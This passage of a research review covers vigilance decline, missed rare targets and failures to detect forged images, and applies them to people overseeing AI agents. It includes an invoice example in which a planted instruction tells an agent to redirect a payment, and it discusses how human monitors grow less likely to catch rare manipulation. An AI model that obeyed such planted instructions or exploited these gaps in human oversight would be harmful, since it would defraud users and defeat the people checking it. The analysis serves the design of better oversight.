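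Depletion makes it harder to explain why a phone call sharply improves performance, or why feedback helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment from 2026 in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. The experimenters calculated sensitivity from hit and false-alarm rates, so the measurement problem could have affected their figures. Even so, a person whose capacity had run out shouldn't do much better just because they know their score.

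An alternative explanation is that people still have the capacity to pay attention, but get bored and let their minds wander, or decide that the task isn't worth the effort. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the drift towards other thoughts or media. Mackworth's danger zone suggests that motivation has limits, or perhaps that a warning about stakes doesn't make a tedious task more interesting. Jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, and caffeine reduces the effect, so boredom in the human sense is unlikely to be the full explanation.

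A third explanation is that people learn how rare signals are. Participants often expect too many at first, partly because practice sessions tend to include more of them, and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. People initially reported more signals than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the number of signals. People who train with frequent signals also detect more of them later, even if signals have become rare. On this account, people can adopt a stricter criterion without being tired, and an overseer who correctly learns that manipulation is rare could become less likely to report it. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, except that the change happens during the watch.

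Momentary lapses are the fourth candidate explanation, and computational models can separate them from changes in criterion. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises depletion theory for offering at best a "qualitative and vague" model. The closely related *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* uses a model in which people either attend or guess on each trial, and attributes a clear fall in detection to a stricter criterion, more lapses and a change in how people guessed.

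Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used the same approach for a task more like watching software. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers, and pressed a key if the numbers taken together looked malicious. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but the numbers varied too much for any single one to show which it was. One update in five was malicious, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

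The model gives the probability of pressing the key as

P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + λ × g

where R is the average of the four numbers, κ is the criterion, and τ is the typical error in the person's estimate of the average. The function Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. The lapse rate λ is the share of updates on which the person isn't attending, and g is the chance of pressing the key on those updates.

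Between the first and last four minutes, the lapse rate among the 180 participants analysed rose from about 5% to 7%, and the chance of pressing the key during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. By those averages, lapses caused people to miss about 1.5% of malicious updates at the start and 3% at the end. But participants also became better at estimating the average, and there was no clear change in hits or false alarms overall, so an employer who looked only at the hit rate would not have noticed the increase in inattention. The criterion didn't move, perhaps because signals were so common.

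None of the four explanations accounts for all the findings. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that several causes interact, and Broadbent had rejected the idea of a single theory by 1971.

### Evidence from working life

*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites reports of declining vigilance in air traffic control, power transmission, nuclear plants, video surveillance and baggage screening. This range of jobs makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to watching clocks and flashing lights. The paper doesn't give a rate for any of these jobs, and measuring one at work is difficult because somebody has to know which signals the watcher missed. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that many laboratory studies have become somewhat unrealistic in order to test particular theories.

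In a 1977 review, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, counted about 30 applications of the theory to vigilance from the preceding years, roughly half of them industrial. Across the laboratory and industrial studies, he found that a stricter criterion often explained the entire fall in detection, and that when sensitivity did drop significantly, it fell by around 20%.

Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish "vigilance" from "sustained attention" by how much a person has to do. They use "vigilance" for watching an environment where little happens, such as a long, empty highway, and "sustained attention" for more active work, such as driving in rush-hour traffic. By that distinction, supervising a self-driving car is arguably a vigilance task even in a busy city, because the car does the driving and the person waits for it to fail. Hemmerich and colleagues also report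 that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents, but that figure covers more than declines in attention over time, so it doesn't show how quickly a supervisor's attention would decline.

The laboratory effect shrinks or disappears under some conditions that are common at work, as it did in the experiments with up to 36 sources. Practice can also prevent the decline. In one experiment, people's performance stayed stable throughout the watch after several hundred trials had made detection nearly automatic. Perhaps most relevant to computer displays, Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays visible until someone responds. Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment, whereas a warning light or a line of text can stay visible.

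### How far this applies to watching an AI agent

Watching an agent differs from the clock test in several ways, and vigilance researchers have tested some of these differences separately. The table's last column covers only their experiments.

| Feature | Typical vigilance experiment | Watching an AI agent | What vigilance experiments have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Regular, often 5 to 40 events a minute | Irregular, with bursts and pauses | Pace and irregular timing, mostly with simple signals |
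| Signals | Several in a session | Possibly none for many sessions | Different rates, but always with some signals |
| What the watcher knows | The exact signal | Perhaps only that something could go wrong | Mostly known signals |
| Visibility | Often brief | Text may remain on the screen | Brief and lasting signals, but not agent logs |
| Response | Often only when a signal appears | None, or a reply to each permission prompt | Both, with simple judgements |
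| Length | Minutes to a few hours | Minutes to hours, repeated over weeks | Mainly single sessions |

Long pauses between an agent's steps keep the event rate low, which should limit any loss of sensitivity, but the user can't predict when a burst of steps will follow and so doesn't know when to look. The user may also stop watching. Jerison and Pickett argued in 1963 that some of the decline comes from the watcher's decisions about whether to look at the display. A person with an agent running in another window usually has other things to do, while laboratory participants have little else to do. Text that remains available helps only if the user comes back and reads it before the agent takes a harmful step.

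Requiring a response to every item doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) showed people a stream of images and had them judge each one as short or long. Nine in ten lasted 1.64 seconds and the rest 2.04 seconds. Over time, people chose "long" less often, whether or not it was correct. Their criterion for choosing "long" became stricter, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. They also increasingly failed to respond, but this wasn't the main reason for the shift.

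A permission prompt also requires an answer each time, and users' refusal rates can fall over a coding session. The resemblance is suggestive, but a user who approves a command may have learned to trust the agent or may just want the work finished, while Skinner and colleagues' participants had no agent to trust.

The biggest difference between vigilance experiments and overseeing an AI agent is that manipulation is much rarer than the signals participants see. If one page in 10,000 contained planted instructions and an agent read 100 pages a session, its user would encounter such a page about once in 100 sessions. Measuring a change in the hit rate requires at least several signals per person, so participants never learn to expect none. The experiments may therefore understate how strict a user's criterion becomes.

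Little of this research covers repeated sessions. At a symposium in 1961, one participant reported that watchers made more correct detections and fewer false alarms from one day to the next. Teichner accepted that practice helps, but he suspected that people also try less hard each time. He based this suspicion on his own experience of sitting through such experiments.

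## Studies of rare and multiple targets in radiology and security screening

The low-prevalence effect and satisfaction of search both lead people to miss targets in still images, even though Broadbent concluded that detection holds up while a signal stays visible. The signals in most vigilance experiments come and go, but an X-ray of a suitcase or a breast stays on the screen until the person examining it moves on, as does much of the text an AI agent reads.

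Real searches often involve very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. In laboratory searches, a target traditionally appears in half or all of the displays.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe puts the miss rate for threats in bags at about 20% when threats are common and about 40% when they are rare.

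Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked whether people had overlooked rare targets or had answered too fast. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or an axe, among up to 17 other blurred grey objects. They worked at their own pace, pressing one key for "present" and another for "absent", and completed 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. Half of them could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

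The table gives the results at each prevalence. The values of d′ and c come from applying the usual formulas to the average rates of the group that couldn't make corrections.

| Displays with a tool | Misses, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
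| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Misses tripled because people became less willing to answer "present", while their sensitivity stayed the same. The calculation is rough, since the ten people in this group raised only about six false alarms in total during the 2% block.

The last column suggests that many misses were slips: participants had got used to pressing "absent" and pressed it before they could stop themselves. Those with the correction key initially missed 27% of the tools in the 2% block, then corrected well over half of those misses. Participants without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the miss.

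Fleck and Mitroff point out that a radiologist who spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image is unlikely to make that kind of slip. Someone clicking quickly through an agent's requests might well make it, and an undo button would then help if the action were reversible.

But slips don't explain the whole effect. People still missed many of the rare targets when Wolfe's group gave them "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

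### How general the effect is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.80 standardised units (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13 units, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

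The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback is mostly confirmation that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even drift the other way and start counting borderline items as targets. Someone overseeing an AI agent rarely learns what they have missed, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for them. But the shift also grew as targets became rarer, and manipulated inputs may be far rarer than the 2% to 5% prevalence used in most of the comparisons.

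Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. In the follow-up with airport screeners, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained officers long blocks of bags with few threats and no feedback, and a short block with many threats and feedback. Like untrained volunteers, the officers missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. Because the blocks also differed in feedback, rarity may not explain the whole difference.

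In a hospital study closer to ordinary work, Wolfe's group slipped 100 test cases, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, so cancer was no longer rare, they missed 12%. The researchers had picked the cases, so 30% isn't the hospital's usual miss rate. In Scientific American, Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for about half the cancers that breast screening misses. That estimate assumes that nothing else about the special session made the radiologists more careful, but people who know they are in a study may well try harder.

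Not all research with radiologists has found an effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence made no significant difference to how accurately readers detected disease. If the study's accuracy measure separated sensitivity from the criterion, prevalence could still have shifted the readers' criterion without changing their sensitivity.

### Items that almost never appear

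Laboratory experiments can't easily test targets that appear in far fewer than 1% of displays, because participants would have to search thousands of displays to see a handful of targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of luggage. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials.

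Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve relating detection rate to frequency, which accounted for 92% of the variation in detection rate between items. On such a curve, making an item ten times rarer lowers its detection rate by about the same number of percentage points, whatever its initial frequency.

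The same players did much better with common items than with rare ones, so having less at stake than airport staff can't explain the gap. Some of it might come from unfamiliarity rather than low expectations, since a player who has seen an item only once or twice may not know what it looks like in an X-ray.

The game also shows that the frequency of each kind of target matters, not just the overall frequency. A player could find contraband regularly and still miss the one kind that hardly ever appeared. Mitroff compares this to breast screening, where cancer is present in up to 1% of cases but a particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. By the same reasoning, an overseer who often catches crude planted instructions might do badly with a form of manipulation that turns up once a year, and this weakness wouldn't be visible in an average hit rate across all forms.

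### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

A searcher looks at one item after another, judges each, and at some point gives up. When targets are rare, the searcher might require stronger evidence before calling an item a target, or might give up sooner.

In a 2010 paper, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert tested whether haste alone could explain the misses. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reproduces the paper's summary. If people err because they repeat the same answer quickly, they should also become quick and careless when nearly every bag contains a target. With targets in 98% of simulated bags, false alarms rose, as they would if people had relaxed their criterion, but "present" answers didn't get faster. In a second experiment, they gradually varied the prevalence over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the prevalence,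 while sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the criterion for each item and the point at which people quit searching.

Eye tracking offers a more direct test. Peltier and Becker (2016) reasoned that people who quit early often miss a target because they never looked at it, whereas people with a stricter criterion look at it but fail to identify it. This resembles Kundel and Nodine's distinction between search errors and later errors. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects and also become more conservative in their answers.

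Two recent papers question how much early quitting matters. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to how strongly an item has to register with the searcher. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attribute most misses of rare targets to it. That would make the low-prevalence effect more like the lapses of attention in vigilance experiments. But lapses can't easily explain why false alarms rise when nearly every bag contains a target, so a shift in criterion is probably still part of the explanation.

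### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The US government tests its airport checkpoints by sending people through them with mock weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had got past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of about 95%. That September, The Washington Times (2015) reported that the department's inspector general had found test results at eight airports "disappointing and troubling".

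Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported on another round of tests two years later. They cited a source familiar with the classified findings, who said that checkpoints had failed more than half the time. When asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said this was "in the ballpark". The mock items that got through included knives, guns and explosives (Fortune, 2017).

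These figures measure how often an item gets through the whole checkpoint when someone is trying to beat it, not how often a person misses a weapon on an X-ray. In one of the 2015 tests, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the officer who then patted the tester down failed to find a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. Inspectors attributed the failures at the eight airports to technology and procedures as well as human error. The tests give no false-alarm rate, and the testers' methods may be much harder or easier to detect than those of real smugglers.

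The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* says covert testing is meant to find vulnerabilities, and its public version omits the results. The percentages therefore come largely from unnamed officials. They support the modest conclusion that a checkpoint can fail most of the time against people trying to defeat it, even when its staff are there to look for weapons. Software that inserts fictional threats into real X-ray images tests the screener more directly.

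### From Tuddenham to chest X-rays with added nodules

Rarity affects whether people find a target at all, but people who find one can also miss others in the same image. In 1962, the radiologist William Tuddenham proposed that radiologists who find one abnormality feel satisfied with their reading of the image and stop too early to find the next. The error came to be called "satisfaction of search" after his explanation, but according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, nobody tested that explanation for about 30 years.

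Kevin Berbaum and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays that already showed an abnormality. On half the images, they superimposed an artificial lung nodule that was easier to see. Radiologists missed the original abnormality more often when the nodule was there. They found the same abnormalities fairly often without the nodule, so poor image quality couldn't explain the misses.

Researchers have since reported the effect in X-rays of the abdomen and skeleton and in scans of patients with multiple injuries. By one estimate in the same review, it accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. But when Berbaum's group studied chest images again in 2015, using digital X-rays, the added nodule no longer made radiologists less accurate on the other abnormalities. Radiologists were more reluctant to report those abnormalities, which looks more like a stricter criterion for reporting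 than a failure to see them.

### Measuring the effect outside radiology

In 2010, Mathias Fleck, Ehsan Samei and Stephen Mitroff found the effect in young adults without medical training who searched for letter Ts among Ls. Participants were more likely to miss a faint T if the display also contained one that was easy to see. Mitroff's group prefers the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't imply that satisfaction is the cause.

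Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, designed a task closer to reading a medical image. Participants looked for up to two semi-transparent faces in pictures of dense forest, clicked on each one they found, and decided when to stop. They had an average of 30 seconds per picture. Each scene had three versions, with a conspicuous face, a faint face or both, so the faint face was identical whether it appeared alone or with the conspicuous one.

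| Share of faint faces found | 60 members of the public | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint and conspicuous face together | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Together, when people found the conspicuous face first or found only that one | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Expected for the row above if the first find did no harm | 55.4% | 66.3% |

The last row corrects a bias that Mark Becker and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Studies of second targets often leave out displays in which people found the faint target first. Those tend to be the displays where the faint target was easiest, so the remaining ones show a lower detection rate even if the first find has no effect at all. The expected rate is

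expected rate = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

where p is the detection rate for faint targets that appear alone, and q is the share of double finds in which the conspicuous target came first. If the first find did no harm, people would still miss a share 1 − p of the faint faces. They would find a share p, but only pq of those finds would come after the conspicuous face and so count. For the members of the public, p is 0.583 and q is about 0.88, which gives about 55%. Of the apparent loss of 12 percentage points in that group, roughly three are an artefact and nine are real.

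The radiologists' loss was larger, but only 18 took part, well short of the 40 the researchers calculated they needed for a reliable test. They were also looking for ghostly faces rather than tumours. Still, their training gave them no obvious protection.

The second-target effect is measured against how well people find single targets, so it can also grow or shrink without any change in how often they miss second targets. In *Great expectations*, experimenters gave two groups slightly different instructions that led one to expect more targets. The groups found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of displays that contained two, but differed in the size of the effect. An organisation that cares about harm would want to know the plain miss rate as well.

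### Why people miss the second target

Early evidence went against Tuddenham's explanation. Berbaum's radiologists spent as long on images with an added nodule as on images without one, and in a later eye-tracking study they looked at the original abnormality for just as long. Matthew Cain and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simpler searches and found that they rarely stopped searching right after finding the first target. Radiologists in a 1995 experiment did search for less time when there were two abnormalities, but they had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

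Hollingworth and colleagues object that total viewing time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first target, which can hide a shorter search afterwards. In a 2013 study of chest CT scans by Berbaum's group, radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest. In the forest task, members of the public who missed a faint face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when it was the only face, and for 12.8 seconds when they had already found a conspicuous one, excluding the time spent reporting it.

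People who kept looking longer after a first find also found more second faces and showed a smaller effect. Persistence had a correlation of only −0.32 with the size of the effect, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people. Stephen Adamo, Cain and Mitroff had earlier found a similar link, which remained after they allowed for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task. Early stopping now looks like a more important cause of the misses than it did when the 2021 review appeared, though these findings don't prove that making people search longer would prevent the misses.

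A person who has found one target may also keep looking for more of the same. Mitroff called this being in "tumor mode" in the Live Science article *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. In a simulated baggage search with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these shared a colour or category with the first, and did best when the two were identical. But they still missed more than they would have without a first target. A bias towards similar things therefore contributes to missed second targets but doesn't fully explain them.

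The remaining explanation for missed second targets is that finding the first uses up attention or memory. When Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the screen as soon as it was found, people missed fewer second targets. Satisfaction can't easily explain this, since people had still found a target and had as much reason to stop searching. Adamo and colleagues found that people were especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. Surrounding clutter made a second target harder to find, but the same clutter had no such effect on a lone target.

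The three explanations are compatible, and their importance probably depends on the task. A half-second lapse could matter a great deal when people search a display for only a few seconds. In a document that takes several minutes to read, the same lapse could make a reader miss only something very close to the first find, whereas deciding to stop reading could make them miss everything after it.

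### An example with a document

The following example is an inference from these studies, which used images rather than documents. Suppose an employee checks supplier invoices before an AI agent processes them. On one invoice, a harmless software fault has printed the supplier's address twice in large type at the top. Near the bottom, in ordinary type, someone has planted an instruction for the agent to send the payment to a different account.

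The employee spots the repeated address, notes it and feels that the check has worked. They may then skim the rest or stop reading. If they read on, they may look for other printing faults, and the planted instruction, a neatly printed sentence, doesn't resemble one. They may also still be wondering whether to tell the supplier about the address when their eyes pass over the instruction.

If the figures for the public in the forest task carried over, about 58 in 100 employees would find the planted sentence in an otherwise normal invoice, and about 48 would find it in the invoice with the repeated address. The real numbers could be quite different. *How did I miss that?* notes that the two targets in these experiments are usually the same type, such as two fractures, and that participants are looking for both. Employees may not be looking for planted instructions at all, which would lower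 both figures.

The repeated address could also help the employee find other changes. Unlike a face in a forest, which gives no reason to expect another nearby, it might make a suspicious employee wonder who had edited the invoice. Cary Stothart and James Brockmole found that people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first. The employee may therefore be more likely to read to the end if they take the repeated address for a sign of tampering rather than a printing fault.

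## Studies in which people look for altered images

In most experiments on altered images, participants know that some images may be fake, whereas the employee in the invoice example had no particular reason to suspect a planted instruction. Fakes are also common in these experiments, and false alarms have no consequences. For these reasons, participants usually do better than they would in ordinary work.

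### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one learns to make images the other can't distinguish from real ones. The network added cancerous-looking tissue to images of healthy breasts and replaced tumours with normal-looking tissue in other images.

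A diagnostic AI had correctly classified 363 of the original images. The altered versions changed its answer in 251 cases (69.1%). Removing a tumour changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one did so in 209 of 319. In one sense the AI made no mistake, because the altered images did look like cancer or healthy tissue. In this way they resemble forged records, and they are harder to catch than images with faint added noise. With noise, a radiologist still sees a healthy breast and can tell that a cancer diagnosis doesn't fit.

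Five breast radiologists then labeled each of 436 images, half of them altered, as "real", "not real" or "unsure". They weren't asked to make a diagnosis and didn't see the AI's diagnoses, which might have swayed them. Next, they trained on 100 examples that each showed an original, its altered version and a map of the differences, with no further explanation. After the training, they judged 440 new images.

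In the table, "doubted" means the radiologist called a real image fake or was unsure about it. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with all these doubts treated as false alarms.

| Years of experience | Altered images caught, before and after training | Real images doubted, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% | 1.0, 0.5 |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% | 0.4, 0.4 |
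| 12 | 35%, 51% | under 1%, 3% | at least 2.2, 1.9 |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% | 2.1, 2.2 |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% | 0.1, −0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues think the training showed promise, since two radiologists caught clearly more fakes afterwards. But one of them, who had 13 years of experience, also doubted many more real images, which suggests that this radiologist had become more willing to call any image fake but no better at telling fakes from real images. The other, who had 12 years of experience, caught 16 percentage points more fakes and doubted only a few more real images. None of the five radiologists clearly improved at distinguishing real images from fakes.

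Neither experience nor time spent on each image predicted how well radiologists did. The least experienced radiologist spent about 19 seconds on each image before training and did little better than guessing, while the one who was best at catching fakes spent seven seconds.

In an earlier session, all 100 images were real, although the radiologists didn't know that. Each doubted between 8% and 47% of them. The radiologist with seven years of experience doubted 40%, but only 6% in the next session, when half the images were fake. Seeing fakes may have shown this radiologist what to look for. An overseer who has heard about tampering but never seen an example might therefore raise many false alarms, at least at first.

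### Newer forgeries

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested whether four radiologists could spot chest X-rays made with two general-purpose image generators that anyone can use, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The generators either created a diseased X-ray from a written description or edited a healthy person's real X-ray to show the disease. The radiologists caught 56% of the images made from text alone but only 34% of the edited ones, which are closer to what someone tampering with a patient's file would produce.

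A larger group did better with a smaller set of images. *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams in which 182 radiologists judged 20 AI-generated images and 10 real ones. They caught 75% of the fakes on average, but the rate varied widely between images. Only 24% of the radiologists recognized the most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head.

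In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers, to judge photographs of tumours and western blots (images whose dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains). Half were published images, and the other half were versions that ChatGPT had edited to reverse the apparent result. The researchers flagged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the genuine ones, so they did no better than guessing.

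Luo and colleagues typically made five to ten attempts at each forgery and discarded the failures, so the result doesn't show how often a single attempt would produce a convincing fake. The selection is still fairly realistic, because a forger would also discard failures.

The next table compares the four studies. The mammogram figures are averages for the five radiologists before training, and d′ is again calculated from the published rates.

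| Images | Share that were fake | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mammograms | 50% | 46% | 17% | 0.8 |
| AI-generated and AI-edited chest X-rays | 80% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| AI-generated scans of several kinds | 67% | 75% | 17% | 1.6 |
| AI-edited research images | 50% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |

In all four studies, at least half the images were fake. Wang and colleagues point out that a flagged image is less likely to be fake where fakes are rare. If one chest X-ray in 1,000 were fake, and the radiologists caught the same share of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of real images, they would flag about 170 images for every fake they caught. In practice, they would probably need stronger evidence before flagging an image and so miss more fakes, as people do with other rare targets.

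### Before and after a warning

In two studies, radiologists examined images both before and after learning that some had been altered. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists diagnosed 80 lung scans, spending about ten minutes on each, without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Software had added tumours to 30 scans and removed all the tumours from another 30.

The paper reports that the tampering succeeded in 99.2% of cases for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones. Its table of individual diagnoses shows somewhat lower rates for the radiologists alone, who diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with tumours added and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed.

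These figures measure how often the radiologists reached the wrong diagnosis, not how often they noticed something odd. When the researchers asked about this afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything, which was some noise where a tumour had been. Like the radiologists who missed the gorilla, they had been looking for nodules.

The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the tampering in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added tumours, partly because one radiologist spotted a pattern that gave several away, but it was still 90% for removed tumours. When judging individual sites, the radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 sites where there had been none.

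A warning may do little to help people notice that something is missing from an image. When a tumour has been removed, a suspicious radiologist sees only what looks like healthy tissue, whereas an added tumour gives them something to examine. The evidence is thin because it comes from three radiologists and a small number of scans. The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers, and *CT-GAN* suggests that a radiologist who expects to be wrong may not report a suspicion.

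In the other, larger before-and-after study, Tordjman (2026) asked 17 radiologists from six countries to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality, without telling them that ChatGPT had generated half of the images. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the researchers then asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that the set included AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores ranging from 58% to 92%.

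The 41% and 75% figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise in detection. After seeing 77 fakes each, 41% of people realised that any of the images were fake. The 75% is the share of images they classified correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. If the set had contained only one fake, the 41% would probably have been much lower.

As in many surprise experiments, no group saw only real X-rays, so there was also no false-alarm rate. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a video experiment in which some participants watched only authentic videos, five in total, and others watched four authentic videos and a deepfake, a realistic video made or altered with AI. Nobody received a warning, and the researchers asked both groups whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary.

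The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* cites a study in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved only some of their judgements. The warning also had a more consistent effect on their eye movements than whether a face was real or synthetic. People may have searched differently after the warning without finding a reliable sign that a face was synthetic.

### How large a change has to be

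A forged tumour changes what an image shows, but many adversarial images leave the subject intact and slightly alter the pixels' colour values, which usually run from 0 to 255. In an alteration of 4/255, each value may change by up to four steps, or 1.6% of the full range.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants first saw examples of a strong and a weak alteration. Each then judged 50 images, which were ten photographs shown unaltered and with alterations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most images altered by 4/255 or more, and over 80% of those altered by 8/255.

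An attacker may not need changes large enough for people to notice. In the same paper, a standard image classifier correctly identified 74% of the birds in unaltered images. When the images were altered by 1/255, a change people almost always missed, it correctly identified only 0.15%. Classifiers trained to resist such attacks did much better at that level, so protecting a system could force an attacker to make changes that are easier to see.

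Whether people see a change depends on more than its size. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) compared two kinds of adversarial patch (an altered area of an image). In the main tests, the patch was a square covering 14% of the picture. One kind could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its full range. The other had no such limit but blended into the surrounding texture and colours.

In one study, researchers showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of images, each with a clean image and an altered one side by side. Participants could say that the left image was altered, the right one, both or neither. Participants correctly identified one kind of patch 94.5% of the time and a blended kind 4.2% of the time.

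Choosing among the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time. Participants could score 4.2% without being worse than guessers at seeing the patch, because they could say that both images were clean when they saw no difference. If they had been forced to choose left or right, they would have scored at least about 50%, and perhaps more if the patch had left a faint impression.

### Why results on forgeries date quickly

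How many fakes people catch depends heavily on the tool that made them. *CT-GAN* includes a test of a cruder method, in which software pasted images of real tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists examined ten of these scans and ten genuine scans of cancer patients, and caught all ten fakes but wrongly doubted three genuine ones. The pasted tumours had visible flaws, such as airways that ended abruptly and grain that didn't match the surrounding tissue.

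More recent tools have left fewer such flaws. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, doctors almost always recognised images from an older generator as AI-generated, but they mistook more than three quarters of the images from newer diffusion models for real images or digitally modified versions of real ones. Because the same study tested both kinds of generator, this contrast is better evidence of progress than a comparison between studies.

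The flaws that radiologists learn to recognise can also disappear. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists overly smooth bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue as the most common signs in Tordjman's fake X-rays. The researchers, who made the fakes with GPT-4o, accepted that updates to the model might remove these flaws. Radiologists missed about one in five of the GPT-4o fakes. When Wang and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, radiologists missed about half of the X-rays it made from text alone. The studies used different radiologists and different mixes of images, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference.

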